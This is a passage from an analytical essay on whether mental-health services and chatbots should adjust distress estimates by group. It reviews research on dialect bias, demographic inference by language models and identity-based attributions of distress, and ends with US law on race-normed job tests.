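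*The Application of AI to Ecological Momentary Assessment Data in Suicide Research* reports that failure to complete surveys was an important predictor of suicide attempts after people left hospital. A service that waits for enough data before responding could therefore neglect some of the people at greatest risk. Fitting a personal model too early is also risky, because a general model adjusted to a user with too few records may learn noise, according to *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Behavioural Forecasting* (2026).

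### Storing a history of distress

A personal baseline requires keeping a record of when a person felt hopeless or suicidal. An insurer, an employer or a former partner in a custody dispute could use that record against them, and a leak can't be undone. A demographic norm requires much less information about the individual, which is an advantage for someone who doesn't trust the service.

Many people decline to share this kind of data. Seabrook, Kern and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Depression From Language-Based Emotion Dynamics*, invited users of a mood-tracking app to share their Facebook or Twitter posts. Of 1,518 people who downloaded the app, 223 agreed, and only 78 had posted enough for the analysis. The app protected their privacy fairly well. It processed posts on the user's phone, uploaded only the time, the number of words and the number of emotion words, and then deleted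 the text from its memory.

A service could store even less by keeping only the number of a person's past reports, their average and their variance, which are enough to update the person's usual level and spread. But it could then no longer remove an early crisis from the baseline or look for a slow decline. A compromise would be to keep dated scores for a limited period and delete the messages behind them.

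The case for collecting location and phone use is weaker, since these data are intrusive and have had mixed results. They added little in Colorado. In one of the suicide studies, the best models needed self-reports, and sensor data had negligible accuracy. Balliu and colleagues found a larger benefit. Adding phone data to the student's past level and the day of the study cut the average percentage error of their separate models by 66 per cent, but improved the share of variation explained by only 7 per cent.

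### Adding a fixed level

Jacobson and Truax intended the reliable change index to be used with a fixed cut-off between the dysfunctional and normal ranges. To count as recovered, a patient had to change by more than measurement error and also cross the cut-off. In their example, higher scores are better and the cut-off is 50. A patient who improves from 32.5 to 47.5 has an index of 3.16, so the change is reliable, but the patient hasn't recovered because 47.5 is still below the cut-off.

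A service looking for people who need help should require only one of the two conditions. With the earlier questionnaire, where a change of 6 points is reliable, and an illustrative cut-off of 13, the results would be:

| Usual score | Score now | Reliable rise | Above the fixed level | Follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 8 | 9 | No | No | No |
| 11 | 14 | No | Yes | Yes |
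| 20 | 20 | No | Yes | Yes |

The Los Angeles programme used a fixed level of this kind, offering in-person care to students who scored at least 75 out of 100 at the start or said they were currently suicidal, whatever was usual for them. Varidel and colleagues combined the two approaches in their predictions. They estimated each patient's chance of entering a fixed category of high suicidal thoughts within 60 days, and suggested a separate flag for reports outside the patient's own predicted range. That flag could draw attention to someone whose suicidal thoughts have just begun but are not yet severe.

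ASEBA's software for children also compares scores with both the child's own past and norms. Achenbach describes an app that tests whether a child's scores have changed since intake by more than chance would explain. But the norms differ between societies, and the fixed level has to be the same for everyone to protect people whose whole group is badly off.

Using the same cutoff for everyone brings back part of the original problem, because reticent people reach it later than frank people who feel equally bad. Comparing reticent people's scores with their own baseline makes up for this if they were well when the baseline was set. Both rules miss a man who was already depressed at his first visit and has scored 9, below the cutoff, ever since. To find him, someone has to ask about more than his score, such as whether he still sees his friends or how long he has felt this way.

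## Guessing a person's group from dialect before adjusting

A chatbot may have only a message to work with, without a questionnaire score or a history. If its designers believe that some group understates its distress, the system could guess from the wording that the writer belongs to that group, look up the group's norm and raise its estimate of the writer's distress. A mistake at any of these steps can make the estimate wrong.

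Researchers have mostly studied the steps separately. Much of their work concerns African American Vernacular English, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. For example, "I be out every Friday" means the speaker usually goes out on Fridays.

### False alarms for anger

The best evidence that dialect distorts the reading of emotion comes from *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025). The researchers calculated a dialect score for each of 2.7 million tweets sent from the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014, averaging measures of features such as habitual "be", "ain't", slang and certain uses of profanity. People then labelled the emotions in 875 of the tweets, about half of which had high dialect scores. Only African American speakers of the dialect labelled the high-scoring tweets.

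Among tweets that the judges considered free of anger, SpanEmo, a popular emotion-recognition model, detected anger in 25 per cent of those in General American English and 60 per cent of those with high dialect scores. GPT-4o-mini produced fewer false positives for anger (12 per cent on average), but they were 2.8 times as common in the dialect tweets. It also missed joy four times as often in those tweets.

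Swearing seems to be part of the reason. It influenced the models and the judges who didn't speak the dialect more than it influenced the judges who did. Dorn and colleagues suggest that outsiders can mistake a playful exaggeration for hostility, such as "Get your lazy behind out of bed" instead of "Get out of bed".

The size of the difference is uncertain. Only three judges spoke the dialect, and one or two of them labelled each dialect tweet. But they agreed well about anger and generally saw more of it than the other judges did, so the false alarms don't simply reflect a reluctance to call a tweet angry. The researchers also used a very low threshold for SpanEmo, counting an emotion as present if its score was at least 0.05. A stricter threshold would have produced fewer false alarms in both kinds of tweet. But GPT-4o-mini gave labels rather than scores, and the ratio between its two rates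 was even larger.

Anger is not the same as distress, and few tweets are appeals for help. But SpanEmo also missed sadness about three times as often in the dialect tweets. The model is more likely to wrongly label people who write in the dialect as angry, and to miss their sadness.

### Neighbourhoods and individuals

Dorn and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between their dialect score and the Black share of a neighbourhood's population in census data. This suggests that the score partly reflects the way many Black people in Los Angeles write. The correlation doesn't show that the score can identify a Black user, because the census data describe the neighbourhood a tweet came from rather than the person who wrote it.

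Suppose that in every part of a city, 30 per cent of Black residents and 3 per cent of other residents write in the dialect. The table compares two of the city's neighbourhoods.

| | 10% of residents are Black | 70% of residents are Black |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Residents who write in the dialect | 5.7% | 21.9% |
| Dialect writers who are not Black | 47% | 4% |
| Black residents who do not write in the dialect | 70% | 70% |

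Across such neighbourhoods, the share of residents who write in the dialect rises in a straight line with the Black share of the population, so the correlation between the two shares is 1. Yet a system that inferred race from dialect would miss 70 per cent of Black residents in every neighbourhood. In the first neighbourhood, almost half of the people it identified as Black would not be Black. Among individual residents there, the correlation between being Black and writing in the dialect is only 0.35.

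Dorn and colleagues themselves point out that many Black Americans don't use the dialect and that some other people do, including people in queer communities, which have adopted some of its features. People also change how they write to suit their readers, so someone who tweets in the dialect may describe their symptoms to a clinic's chatbot in standard English.

### From a wrong guess to a wrong correction

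Suppose a group makes up 12 per cent of a service's users. A classifier recognises 80 per cent of its members from their messages and correctly clears 95 per cent of everyone else. For 1,000 users, the results are:

| | Members | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adjusted | 96 | 44 |
| Not adjusted | 24 | 836 |

Of the 140 people whose reports the service adjusts, 44, or 31 per cent, don't belong to the group. The share is this high because outsiders outnumber members by more than seven to one, even though the classifier is wrong about only one outsider in twenty.

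Now suppose members underreport distress by 2 points on average, while other users report accurately on average. In both groups, personal tendencies have a standard deviation of 3 points. As in the first section, adding 2 points improves the estimate for about 63 per cent of the adjusted members and worsens it for 37 per cent. For the 44 outsiders, these percentages are reversed. Overall, the estimate improves for about 55 per cent of the adjusted people and worsens for 45 per cent.

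The mean squared error among the adjusted people still falls, from 11.7 to 10.3. For any one of them, the adjustment is only slightly more likely to help than to hurt, but a designer who looked only at the average would conclude that the system works. Across all 1,000 users, the mean squared error falls only from 9.5 to 9.3, compared with 9.0 if the service knew exactly who belonged to the group.

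A smaller correction would be more accurate. Only 69 per cent of the adjusted people are members, so the average underreporting among everyone adjusted is 1.4 points. Adding 1.4 points instead of 2 reduces the mean squared error for these people to 9.9. If the group made up less than about 6 per cent of users, most of the adjusted people would be outsiders, and adding 2 points would make the estimates worse on average.

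Guessing a person's group afresh from every message would also make it unreliable to compare her reports over time. If a woman wrote more formally one week than the week before, the service might stop adjusting her report, and her distress would appear to fall by 2 points.

### When the errors are connected

The calculation assumes that the members the classifier recognises underreport as much as those it misses, and that the service assesses distress equally well in every dialect. Both assumptions may be wrong, so the table shows how the results for the 140 adjusted people change without them.

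| Assumption | Mean squared error before adding 2 points | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors are unconnected | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Recognised members are franker than those the classifier misses | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| The system reads dialect messages as 2 points more distressed than it should | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| The system reads dialect messages as 2 points less distressed than it should | 21.2 | 11.7 |

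In the second row, the recognised members underreport by 1.5 points and the missed members by 4, which keeps the group's average at 2. This could happen if people who write to a chatbot in their own dialect are more at ease with it and so hold less back. The benefit of the adjustment then almost disappears, and the most reticent members get no correction.

In the last two rows, the wording that leads the classifier to assign someone to the group also distorts the reading of their distress. The group adjustment makes the error worse if the system already exaggerates distress in dialect messages, but happens to compensate if the system overlooks it.

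The Los Angeles results suggest that the same model could lead a service to overestimate or underestimate distress. A service that used SpanEmo would tend to exaggerate the distress of people who write in the dialect if it treated anger as a sign of distress, and to overlook their distress if it looked for sadness. Designers couldn't use a survey showing that the group underreports on questionnaires to decide which way to adjust. They would need to test the system on dialect messages from people whose distress they had measured in some other way. If the test showed that the system misreads the dialect, fixing that would be better than adjusting the scores of everyone who seems to belong to the group.

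### Language and depression in Black and white Americans

Adding points is even less useful if a system's usual signs of depression are weak indicators of depression in members of a group. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024), Rai, Stade and colleagues studied the Facebook posts of 868 Americans, half of them Black and half white, matched for age and gender. The participants also completed the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire.

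People with depression tend to use words such as "I" and "my" more often. Among white participants, use of these words rose with the severity of depression, but among Black participants it didn't. Some kinds of negative language, such as words about being worthless or an outsider, were also associated with depression only in white participants.

The researchers then trained models to predict depression scores from posts, using similar amounts of text from each group. The table shows the correlations between predicted and actual scores.

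| Model trained on | Tested on white users | Tested on Black users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White users | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training on Black users' posts therefore didn't help to predict Black users' depression. That model even did somewhat better on white users.

Suppose depression scores have a standard deviation of 6 points in both groups, and a model rates someone's posts as two standard deviations more depressed than average. The best estimate of that person's depression score is 4.7 points above average if they are white, but only 1.6 points above if they are Black. The model would give nearly all Black users an estimate close to their group's average, whether they were well or severely depressed. Adding 2 points to all these estimates would not help distinguish the depressed users from the rest.

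Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze's earlier study, *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), found a similar pattern. In two datasets, the use of negative-emotion words clearly distinguished depressed people from others only in white groups.

Rai and colleagues suggested that depression may not show in Black Americans' language, or may show in signs the study didn't measure, such as tone of voice. In *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) offered another explanation. Facebook posts are public, and people who face racism as well as the stigma of mental illness may keep their distress for more private settings. He also noted that posts give little context, that one of the models was old and trained on books and Wikipedia, and that Black Americans differ greatly among themselves. If he is right, a private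 conversation with a chatbot might reveal much more than a Facebook post.

De Freitas presented no new data, but a small study of clinical interviews fits his explanation. Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, asked GPT-4o-mini to identify depression from interview transcripts. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of people with depression and the share of people without it that the model classified correctly. Balanced accuracy was 0.84 for African American participants, 0.69 for Hispanic participants and 0.66 for white participants. However, only nine of the African American participants had depression, so missing one more of them would have lowered the group's figure by nearly 0.06. The study also used a newer model and a different setting, and either could explain why its results differ from those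 for Facebook.

Label bias is possible in both studies, because they checked the models against depression questionnaires, on which some participants may have understated their distress.

### Models that guess unasked

A service can guess people's groups even if nobody designed it to. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández simulated conversations in which users mentioned food, hobbies and other topics stereotypically associated with a group. They used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to estimate which group the model had associated with the user. After conversations about stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time for Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral conversations. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from 0 to 24.6 per cent.

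When the simulated users asked directly about their race or another characteristic, the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2 per cent of answers. But the guesses did affect some other answers, as when Llama was asked for a story about a festival from the user's own culture and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. A company therefore can't find out whether its chatbot makes such guesses just by asking it.

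*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested how readily 18 models guess a writer's demographic group without evidence. The researchers gave the models neutral questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked them to infer who had written them. GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. When models guessed a race, they overwhelmingly guessed white. Because the researchers requested the guesses, the results don't show how often models make them unprompted. But a system that used such guesses to adjust distress reports would tend to apply the white norm to Black users who write in standard English.

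Other audits looked for changes in the answers themselves. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested five fairly small models on conversations that were identical except for cultural hints. Hints associated with Black users changed the film recommendations of all five models, while hints associated with white users had no significant effect on any of them. This may be because the models already treat a user as white when race is unspecified.

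Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added the same new question to real people's earlier conversations with chatbots. Llama 3 answered Black and white users differently on just under half of the medical questions. Both models tested were more likely to recommend medical attention to Black, Asian and Hispanic users than to white users with the same symptoms. In effect, the models applied a lower cut-off for referral to these three groups, although nobody had chosen it or checked whether it was justified.

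That study can't show that dialect caused the differences. The conversations also differed in topic, and some users may have stated their ethnicity. Most of the Black participants came from Africa, so probably few of them wrote in African American English.

Studies that isolate the wording suggest that dialect can matter a lot. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels. It found the strongest effects for dialect and explicit labels, according to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026). Weeber and colleagues compared six cues other than dialect in seven models. They found that the choice of cue could change which groups appeared to be treated differently, and that explicit statements produced more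 bias than subtler cues. An audit that changes only users' names could therefore miss a problem with dialect.

A model also might not treat dialect as a stand-in for race. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused fewer requests worded in African American English, but more requests from users who said they were Black. The dialect requests all used one artificial template, so the result may not hold for how people really write. Most of the models in these audits are also small or old by late-2026 standards, and they differ so much that each new model needs its own test.

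### Asking people which group they belong to

A service that wants to use a group norm could ask users about their group instead of guessing. In the earlier example, the classifier correctly adjusts 96 members and wrongly adjusts 44 outsiders. Each wrong adjustment adds as much squared error on average as a correct one removes, so the net benefit is the same as adjusting 52 members and no outsiders. Asking would be as accurate as guessing if 52 of the 120 members, or 43 per cent, answered. This assumes that nobody answers falsely and that those who answer underreport as much as other members.

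Asking people which group they belong to also tells them that their group may affect how the service interprets their reports, and gives them a chance to refuse. If a system guesses their group from their wording without telling them, they can't correct a mistake. But even a truthful answer doesn't show how that person tends to report distress. If the service has time for only one question, it could instead ask whether the person tends to play things down, which is about their own habits, though the answer may be unreliable.

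A model may also guess a user's group even when the user has stated it. Neplenbroek and colleagues had some simulated users state their group and then mention topics stereotypically associated with another. When users had said they were white, the probe more often indicated that Gemma associated them with the other group than with the one they had stated. The researchers largely corrected this by altering the model's internal activity to favour the stated group. This technique worked poorly when users had stated no group and the aim was to make the model assume nothing.

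Telling a model to ignore demographics isn't reliable either. Panda and colleagues nearly eliminated guesses about race and gender by instructing models to abstain, but their test asked for the guesses openly. Yan and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore demographics sometimes made its film recommendations more stereotyped. Removing the internal signal associated with a group often worked better, though in some models it also changed responses to other characteristics, such as age.

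### Reading distress accurately in any dialect

A system can interpret a dialect without guessing who is using it. If it learns that "your lazy behind" is often affectionate, it can apply this to anyone who writes the phrase, including a white user who grew up with the dialect. This doesn't change how it reads messages from a Black user who writes in standard English. The correction applies to particular words and not to a whole group, much like dropping the crying item from a depression questionnaire instead of adding points to every man's score. It wouldn't help with people who leave their distress out of their messages.

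Training on more varied text has so far brought only modest improvements. Dorn and colleagues tested Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini that its developers had trained further on sources such as oral histories and community publications. With the original model, false alarms for anger were 2.8 times as common in dialect tweets as in others, and with Latimer they were 2.6 times as common. For disgust, the ratio fell from 2.9 to 2.3. Latimer was slightly less accurate overall. Training on messages about distress, labelled by people who speak the dialect, might help more than training on general text, but a service would need the writers' consent to collect them.

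Another approach is to train a model to do as well as possible for the group on which it currently performs worst. Developers need to know the groups of the people in the training data, but they can use the finished model without knowing or guessing a user's group. Junias and colleagues tried this with an older language model that had failed to detect any of the depressed Hispanic participants. Its balanced accuracy for Hispanic participants rose from 0.50, no better than chance, to 0.78. For African American participants it hardly changed, while for white participants it fell from 0.75 to 0.65. Only three Hispanic participants had depression, so the improvement may not hold in a larger sample.

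The researchers also trained a version penalised for differences between groups. It classified nearly everyone as depressed, so it detected at least 98 per cent of depressed people in every group, but its balanced accuracy was below 0.6 for all three groups. Detection rates alone would make this version look excellent and fair, so a developer who checks whether a system works equally well across dialects has to compare false alarms as well as missed cases.

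## Chatbots that explain distress by a stated identity

Users often tell a chatbot which group they belong to, so it doesn't have to guess from their wording. In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how six language models use this information when someone is in distress. They took social media posts about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or loneliness and put one short sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant", in front of each. They excluded posts that already mentioned the writer's race, religion, sexuality, gender identity, disability or immigration status, so any link between the identity and the distress had to come from the model.

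A Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts supplied 654 posts with suicidal content and 153 that expressed only loneliness or a lack of love. A separate collection, SH-Detection, supplied 500 posts about self-harm. Each post had 16 versions. Nine gave the writer a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant) and four gave a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). Two began "I'm a student" or "I'm a teacher", to test whether any personal detail would have the same effect, and one left the post unchanged. The models answered every version under two sets of instructions, one that asked only for a helpful and empathetic reply and one that the researchers developed with a clinician.

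A seventh model, GPT-5-nano, judged whether each reply presented the identity as a cause of the distress. One of the researchers checked 50 of its judgements, agreed with 24 of the 25 attributions it had flagged, and found none in 25 replies it had not flagged. Because this second sample was so small, the check can't rule out that the model missed attributions in as many as 11 per cent of all unflagged replies, so the true rates could be well above the reported ones.

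### Similar crisis help, different explanations

Under the simple instructions, the stated identity hardly affected the models' response to danger. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini recognised suicide risk in about half of the suicidal posts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 96 to 98 per cent, but each model's rates for marginalised and majority identities differed by less than 2 percentage points. The models also provided crisis resources, such as a suicide hotline, at nearly identical rates for both groups.

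Their explanations of the distress differed more. The table shows how often the two models with the largest effects attributed distress to the stated identity.

| Model and stated identity | Suicidal posts from Reddit | SH-Detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, majority | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, marginalised | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, immigrant | 14% | 34% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, majority | 0.5% | 0.2% |
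| Qwen3.5-9B, marginalised | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, immigrant | 11% | 20% |

Three other models showed the same tendency, with gaps of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity. No model attributed distress to being a student or teacher in more than 1.4 per cent of replies.

One writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent and a relationship. When the post began "I'm White", the reply listed "financial worries" among the sources of stress. Beginning the post with "I'm an immigrant" replaced that phrase with "your immigration status" in an otherwise almost identical sentence. Another writer wanted to die and feared a husband's reaction. The model inferred shame about "your emotions" if the writer was straight and about "your bisexuality" if the writer was bisexual.

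Across all six models, 5.8 per cent of replies to the loneliness posts attributed distress to a marginalised identity, compared with 1.9 per cent of replies to the suicidal posts from the same forum. This may be because models rely more on standard crisis messages when answering suicidal posts, which leaves less room for explanation.

ChatGPT, a widely used product, has the same tendency. Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, put 50 real counselling questions to ChatGPT 5.3 in March 2026. They asked each question three times as written, three times with a statement that the writer was straight, and three times with a stated LGBTQIA+ identity. ChatGPT mentioned the identity for 39 of the 50 questions when it was LGBTQIA+ and for 2 when it was straight. It emphasised an LGBTQIA+ identity unnecessarily for 9 questions, and a straight identity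 for none. When a gay man asked why he could no longer laugh, for instance, ChatGPT brought up past rejection and the use of humour as a shield. Callihoo and colleagues counted a question if any of its three replies showed the behaviour, so the rates per reply are probably lower.

### How an explanation differs from an adjusted score

A group adjustment changes the estimate of how much someone suffers, while a chatbot that attributes distress to identity can leave that estimate unchanged and supply a cause the person never gave. A patient may never learn that a clinic added 2 points to their score, but an immigrant who wrote about rent can see that the reply is about immigration status and object. However, someone who feels suicidal may not have the energy to argue, and may stop writing.

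Models can also come close to adjusting the level of distress. In *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025) gave four models people's accounts of emotional experiences, hid any words that named the emotion, and asked the models to name it. All four chose less intense emotions when told that the user came from a "Confucian" culture, a category that includes China and Japan. If people in these countries tend to play down their distress, this shift is in the wrong direction, because it makes an already muted account look even milder. However, the models named the right emotion only 12 to 18 per cent of the time.

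The generalisation behind an attribution may well be true. Goel and colleagues cite extensive evidence that discrimination and stigma harm mental health. But this says little about why one particular person is distressed. Suppose depression is twice as common in a group as elsewhere, and discrimination causes all of the excess. Half of the group's depressed members would then have been depressed anyway. Suppose also that three-quarters of those whose depression does come from discrimination would mention it in a post about their troubles. Among depressed members who don't mention it, the share whose depression comes from discrimination is:

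(0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5) = 0.2

A chatbot that told all of them that discrimination had caused their depression would be wrong four times out of five. It would be wrong less often if some of them had kept quiet about discrimination, perhaps because they expected nobody to believe them. Discrimination can also worsen a depression that it didn't start.

The experiment may make the models' responses look less reasonable than they are. People usually mention things they consider relevant, so a real user who begins with "I'm an immigrant" may be hinting at a problem. The researchers added such sentences without intending a hint, but nothing in the messages showed that. "I'm White" is a less natural way to hint at a problem, so part of the gap between the groups could reflect a sensible reading of the message. This doesn't justify replacing money worries with immigration status, because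 that writer had said what the worry was.

### Effects on the help people get

A wrong explanation can lead to the wrong help. Someone behind on rent may need advice on debt or housing, but a chatbot that attributes the problem to immigration status might suggest a lawyer. Goel and colleagues didn't test whether practical advice changed in this way, but they counted how often the models suggested services for the stated group, such as a hotline for LGBTQ+ people. The table gives averages across the six models for the SH-Detection posts.

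| Stated identity | Distress attributed to it | Service for that group offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immigrant | 11.4% | 2.9% |
| Trans | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Disabled | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Gay | 3.1% | 26.6% |
| Black | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Muslim | 0.4% | 15.5% |

Immigrants were the most likely to have their distress attributed to their identity, but among the least likely to be pointed to support services for people like them. The figures for Muslims show that a model can suggest such services without making any claim about the cause of the distress.

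In the ChatGPT study, the practical advice was mostly similar whatever the identity. One exception was a question from a lesbian mother about how to help a daughter with severe depression and obsessive thinking. All three replies comforted the mother and offered practical strategies only if she asked again. When the same question left out the identity, the replies did not do this. One question out of 50 is weak evidence of a general pattern.

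People make similar assumptions. Goel and colleagues took the term "compassionate othering" from *Compassionate Othering* (Bauer, Wienke and Führer, 2024), a study in which 124 German medical students completed a story about a 22-year-old with abdominal pain. For 71 of the students, the opening added that he had fled to Germany a year earlier. When students gave the pain a psychological cause, those told he had fled chose his experiences as a refugee, while the others chose stress from work or study. The students portrayed the refugee more sympathetically, but only about half of the stories about him included a diagnosis, compared with more than 80 per cent of the others. The stories were invented, so the students might treat real patients differently. The opening also gave no other information about what might be wrong, which makes the students' assumptions more excusable than the models'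 output.

A misleading explanation doesn't always change the diagnosis. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* (Wislocki, 2025) gave four models and 232 mental health professionals descriptions of patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder or a substance use disorder. Some descriptions added a trauma that had happened after the symptoms began. With the trauma added, all four models rated post-traumatic stress disorder as more likely, but three of them still chose the correct diagnosis every time they had to pick one. The professionals were generally more biased than the models.

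Audits of language models' medical decisions have produced mixed results. Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases and varied only the patients' social characteristics. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups than for others. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* covered ten models and found that being a Black transgender woman raised the odds of such a recommendation by half. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) tested four models on ten psychiatric cases. When a case stated or implied that the patient was African American, the diagnoses changed little, but the models often proposed inferior treatments.

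By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) did not find the racial and sex disparities seen when people assess pain. But the models in that audit gave short, structured answers, which left little room for the kind of explanation that Goel and colleagues found, so an audit of this kind could miss the problem.

A chatbot's replies can also be safer for users who fit a stereotype. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum and added short user profiles that varied race, sex and body mass index (BMI). On a safety scale from 0 to 100, three recent open-weight models scored 15 to 25 points higher for users with a low BMI than for users with a high BMI asking the same questions. Replies were also safer for women than for men, and for White users than for Black or Asian users, but these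 gaps were generally under 5 points. The pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders mainly affect thin White women. Very low weight is a medical warning sign, so some extra caution may be right, but heavier people can have eating disorders too, and these questions all came from a forum for people affected by them.

### Instructions written with a clinician

In their second set of instructions, Goel and colleagues told the models to judge how serious the risk was before replying. In a crisis, the model was to reply in no more than about 150 words, expressing concern, acknowledging the person's distress, giving emergency numbers and asking whether they were safe. It was not to offer general advice or coping exercises.

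These instructions reduced the share of replies that attributed distress to a marginalised identity. Averaged across the models, it fell from 1.9 to 0.3 per cent for the suicidal Reddit posts and from 3.6 to 0.8 per cent for SH-Detection. Gemini's rate for immigrants in the Reddit posts fell from 14.4 to 0.3 per cent. For disabled writers, the rate fell only from 3.4 to 2.8 per cent with Qwen and rose slightly with MedGemma, a small medical model. Every model provided crisis resources in at least 93 per cent of its replies.

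The instructions never mentioned identity, so the improvement may have come largely from making the replies shorter and leaving out explanations. The replies also took less account of identity in general. That seems acceptable when someone is in immediate danger, but it could be a loss in a longer conversation about loneliness. A gay teenager whose classmates bully him may not say why they do it, and the reason may not come up if the chatbot never raises the subject.

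Evidence from therapy suggests that how identity comes up matters. In *Experiences of ethnic minoritised young people*, a study of a specialist mental health service, patients valued therapists who were curious and asked about their ethnicity. But *I'm Not Here to Teach You How to Be Gay* cites research in which transgender clients reported that too much emphasis on gender dysphoria had harmed their therapy. One reply in Goel and colleagues' study made a similar mistake, referring to "deep distress" when the writer was cisgender but to "severe depression and gender dysphoria" when the writer was trans.

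### Asking about the cause

Goel and colleagues suggest that models should express uncertainty and invite clarification when they don't know whether an identity is relevant. Psychiatrists can already do this with the Cultural Formulation Interview, which includes the question "Why do you think this is happening to you?", as quoted in *Culture and Context in Mental Health Diagnosing*. The person can answer with discrimination, rent or anything else. A chatbot could ask the same question, or ask an immigrant whether being one has anything to do with how they feel, and base its advice on the answer. If there were signs of danger, it would need to ask about safety first.

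*EPA guidance on cultural competence training* (Schouler-Ocak, Zielke and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends treating patients as experts on their own experience, and warns that training clinicians about other cultures can itself encourage stereotypes.

Questions can carry assumptions too. In *Microaggressions towards lesbian and transgender women*, therapists rated subtly demeaning questions as more relevant for lesbian and transgender clients than for straight cisgender ones. A chatbot that asked only marginalised users whether their identity was the problem would still be singling them out. It could avoid this by asking everyone an open question about the cause of their distress.

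No one has yet shown that asking works better in a chatbot. Goel and colleagues examined only first replies to English posts, so they can't tell whether a model drops a wrong explanation once the user corrects it. Most of the models they tested were small or old, although Gemini 3.8 Flash is recent and had some of the highest rates of attribution. They also had no evidence of how users would feel about the replies. Some users might find an unprompted mention of discrimination presumptuous, while others might be relieved not to have to raise it themselves.

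## What American and European law allows

American and European law both restrict group adjustment most in hiring and allow more of it in medicine. Neither has a rule for distress reports, so lawyers have to reason from the law on job tests, pensions, insurance and personal data.

### Job tests scored by race

The clearest ban on adjusting scores by group grew out of an employment test. The US Employment Service gave job seekers the General Aptitude Test Battery and sent the best scorers to employers. After 1981 it experimented with ranking Black, Hispanic and all other applicants separately, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *The Validity of Testing in Education and Employment* (1993). Staff converted each person's score to a percentile within the person's own group, and employers saw only that percentile. The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*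 gives an example in which a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both came out at the 70th percentile.

A committee of the National Academies defended some adjustment because the test predicted job performance poorly, with an average correlation of about 0.30. As an example, the committee used 136 carpenters who took the test and whose supervisors rated their work.

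| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The test seems unfair to Black carpenters in the first row, since half of the good ones would never have reached an employer. In the second row, it seems to already overrate the Black carpenters who pass, so a correction aimed only at accuracy would lower their scores. The numbers are small, and the supervisors may have been biased. But the two measures often conflict when groups have different averages, for the same reason that calibrated estimates gave equally distressed people different results in the first section. The committee gave more weight to the first measure and recommended that some adjustment continue.

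The Justice Department called the scoring intentional racial discrimination. The Department of Labor proposed suspending the test for two years, but Congress acted before the department issued a final order. Section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, now part of the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices*, forbids employers to change anyone's result on a job-related test because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban expressly covers "different cutoff scores", and it also covers adding points and ranking people within their group. It applies whether the adjustment helps or hurts the group, with no exception for corrections that make scores more accurate. But it governs only tests for hiring and promotion, so it didn't apply to the race norms in the football settlement.

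### Screening applicants for distress

The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers from giving applicants medical examinations, including screening for depression, before a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), a federal appeals court ruled that the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long psychological questionnaire, is a medical examination because its design allows it to reveal mental illness. Employers may require such a test after a conditional offer if everyone entering the same job takes it, as police forces often do.

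Section 106 of the 1991 Act stops employers from using one cut-off for men and another for women, as some clinics do for new parents. The MMPI's usual norms compared men with men and women with women. After the Act, its publisher released combined norms that employers could use for both sexes.

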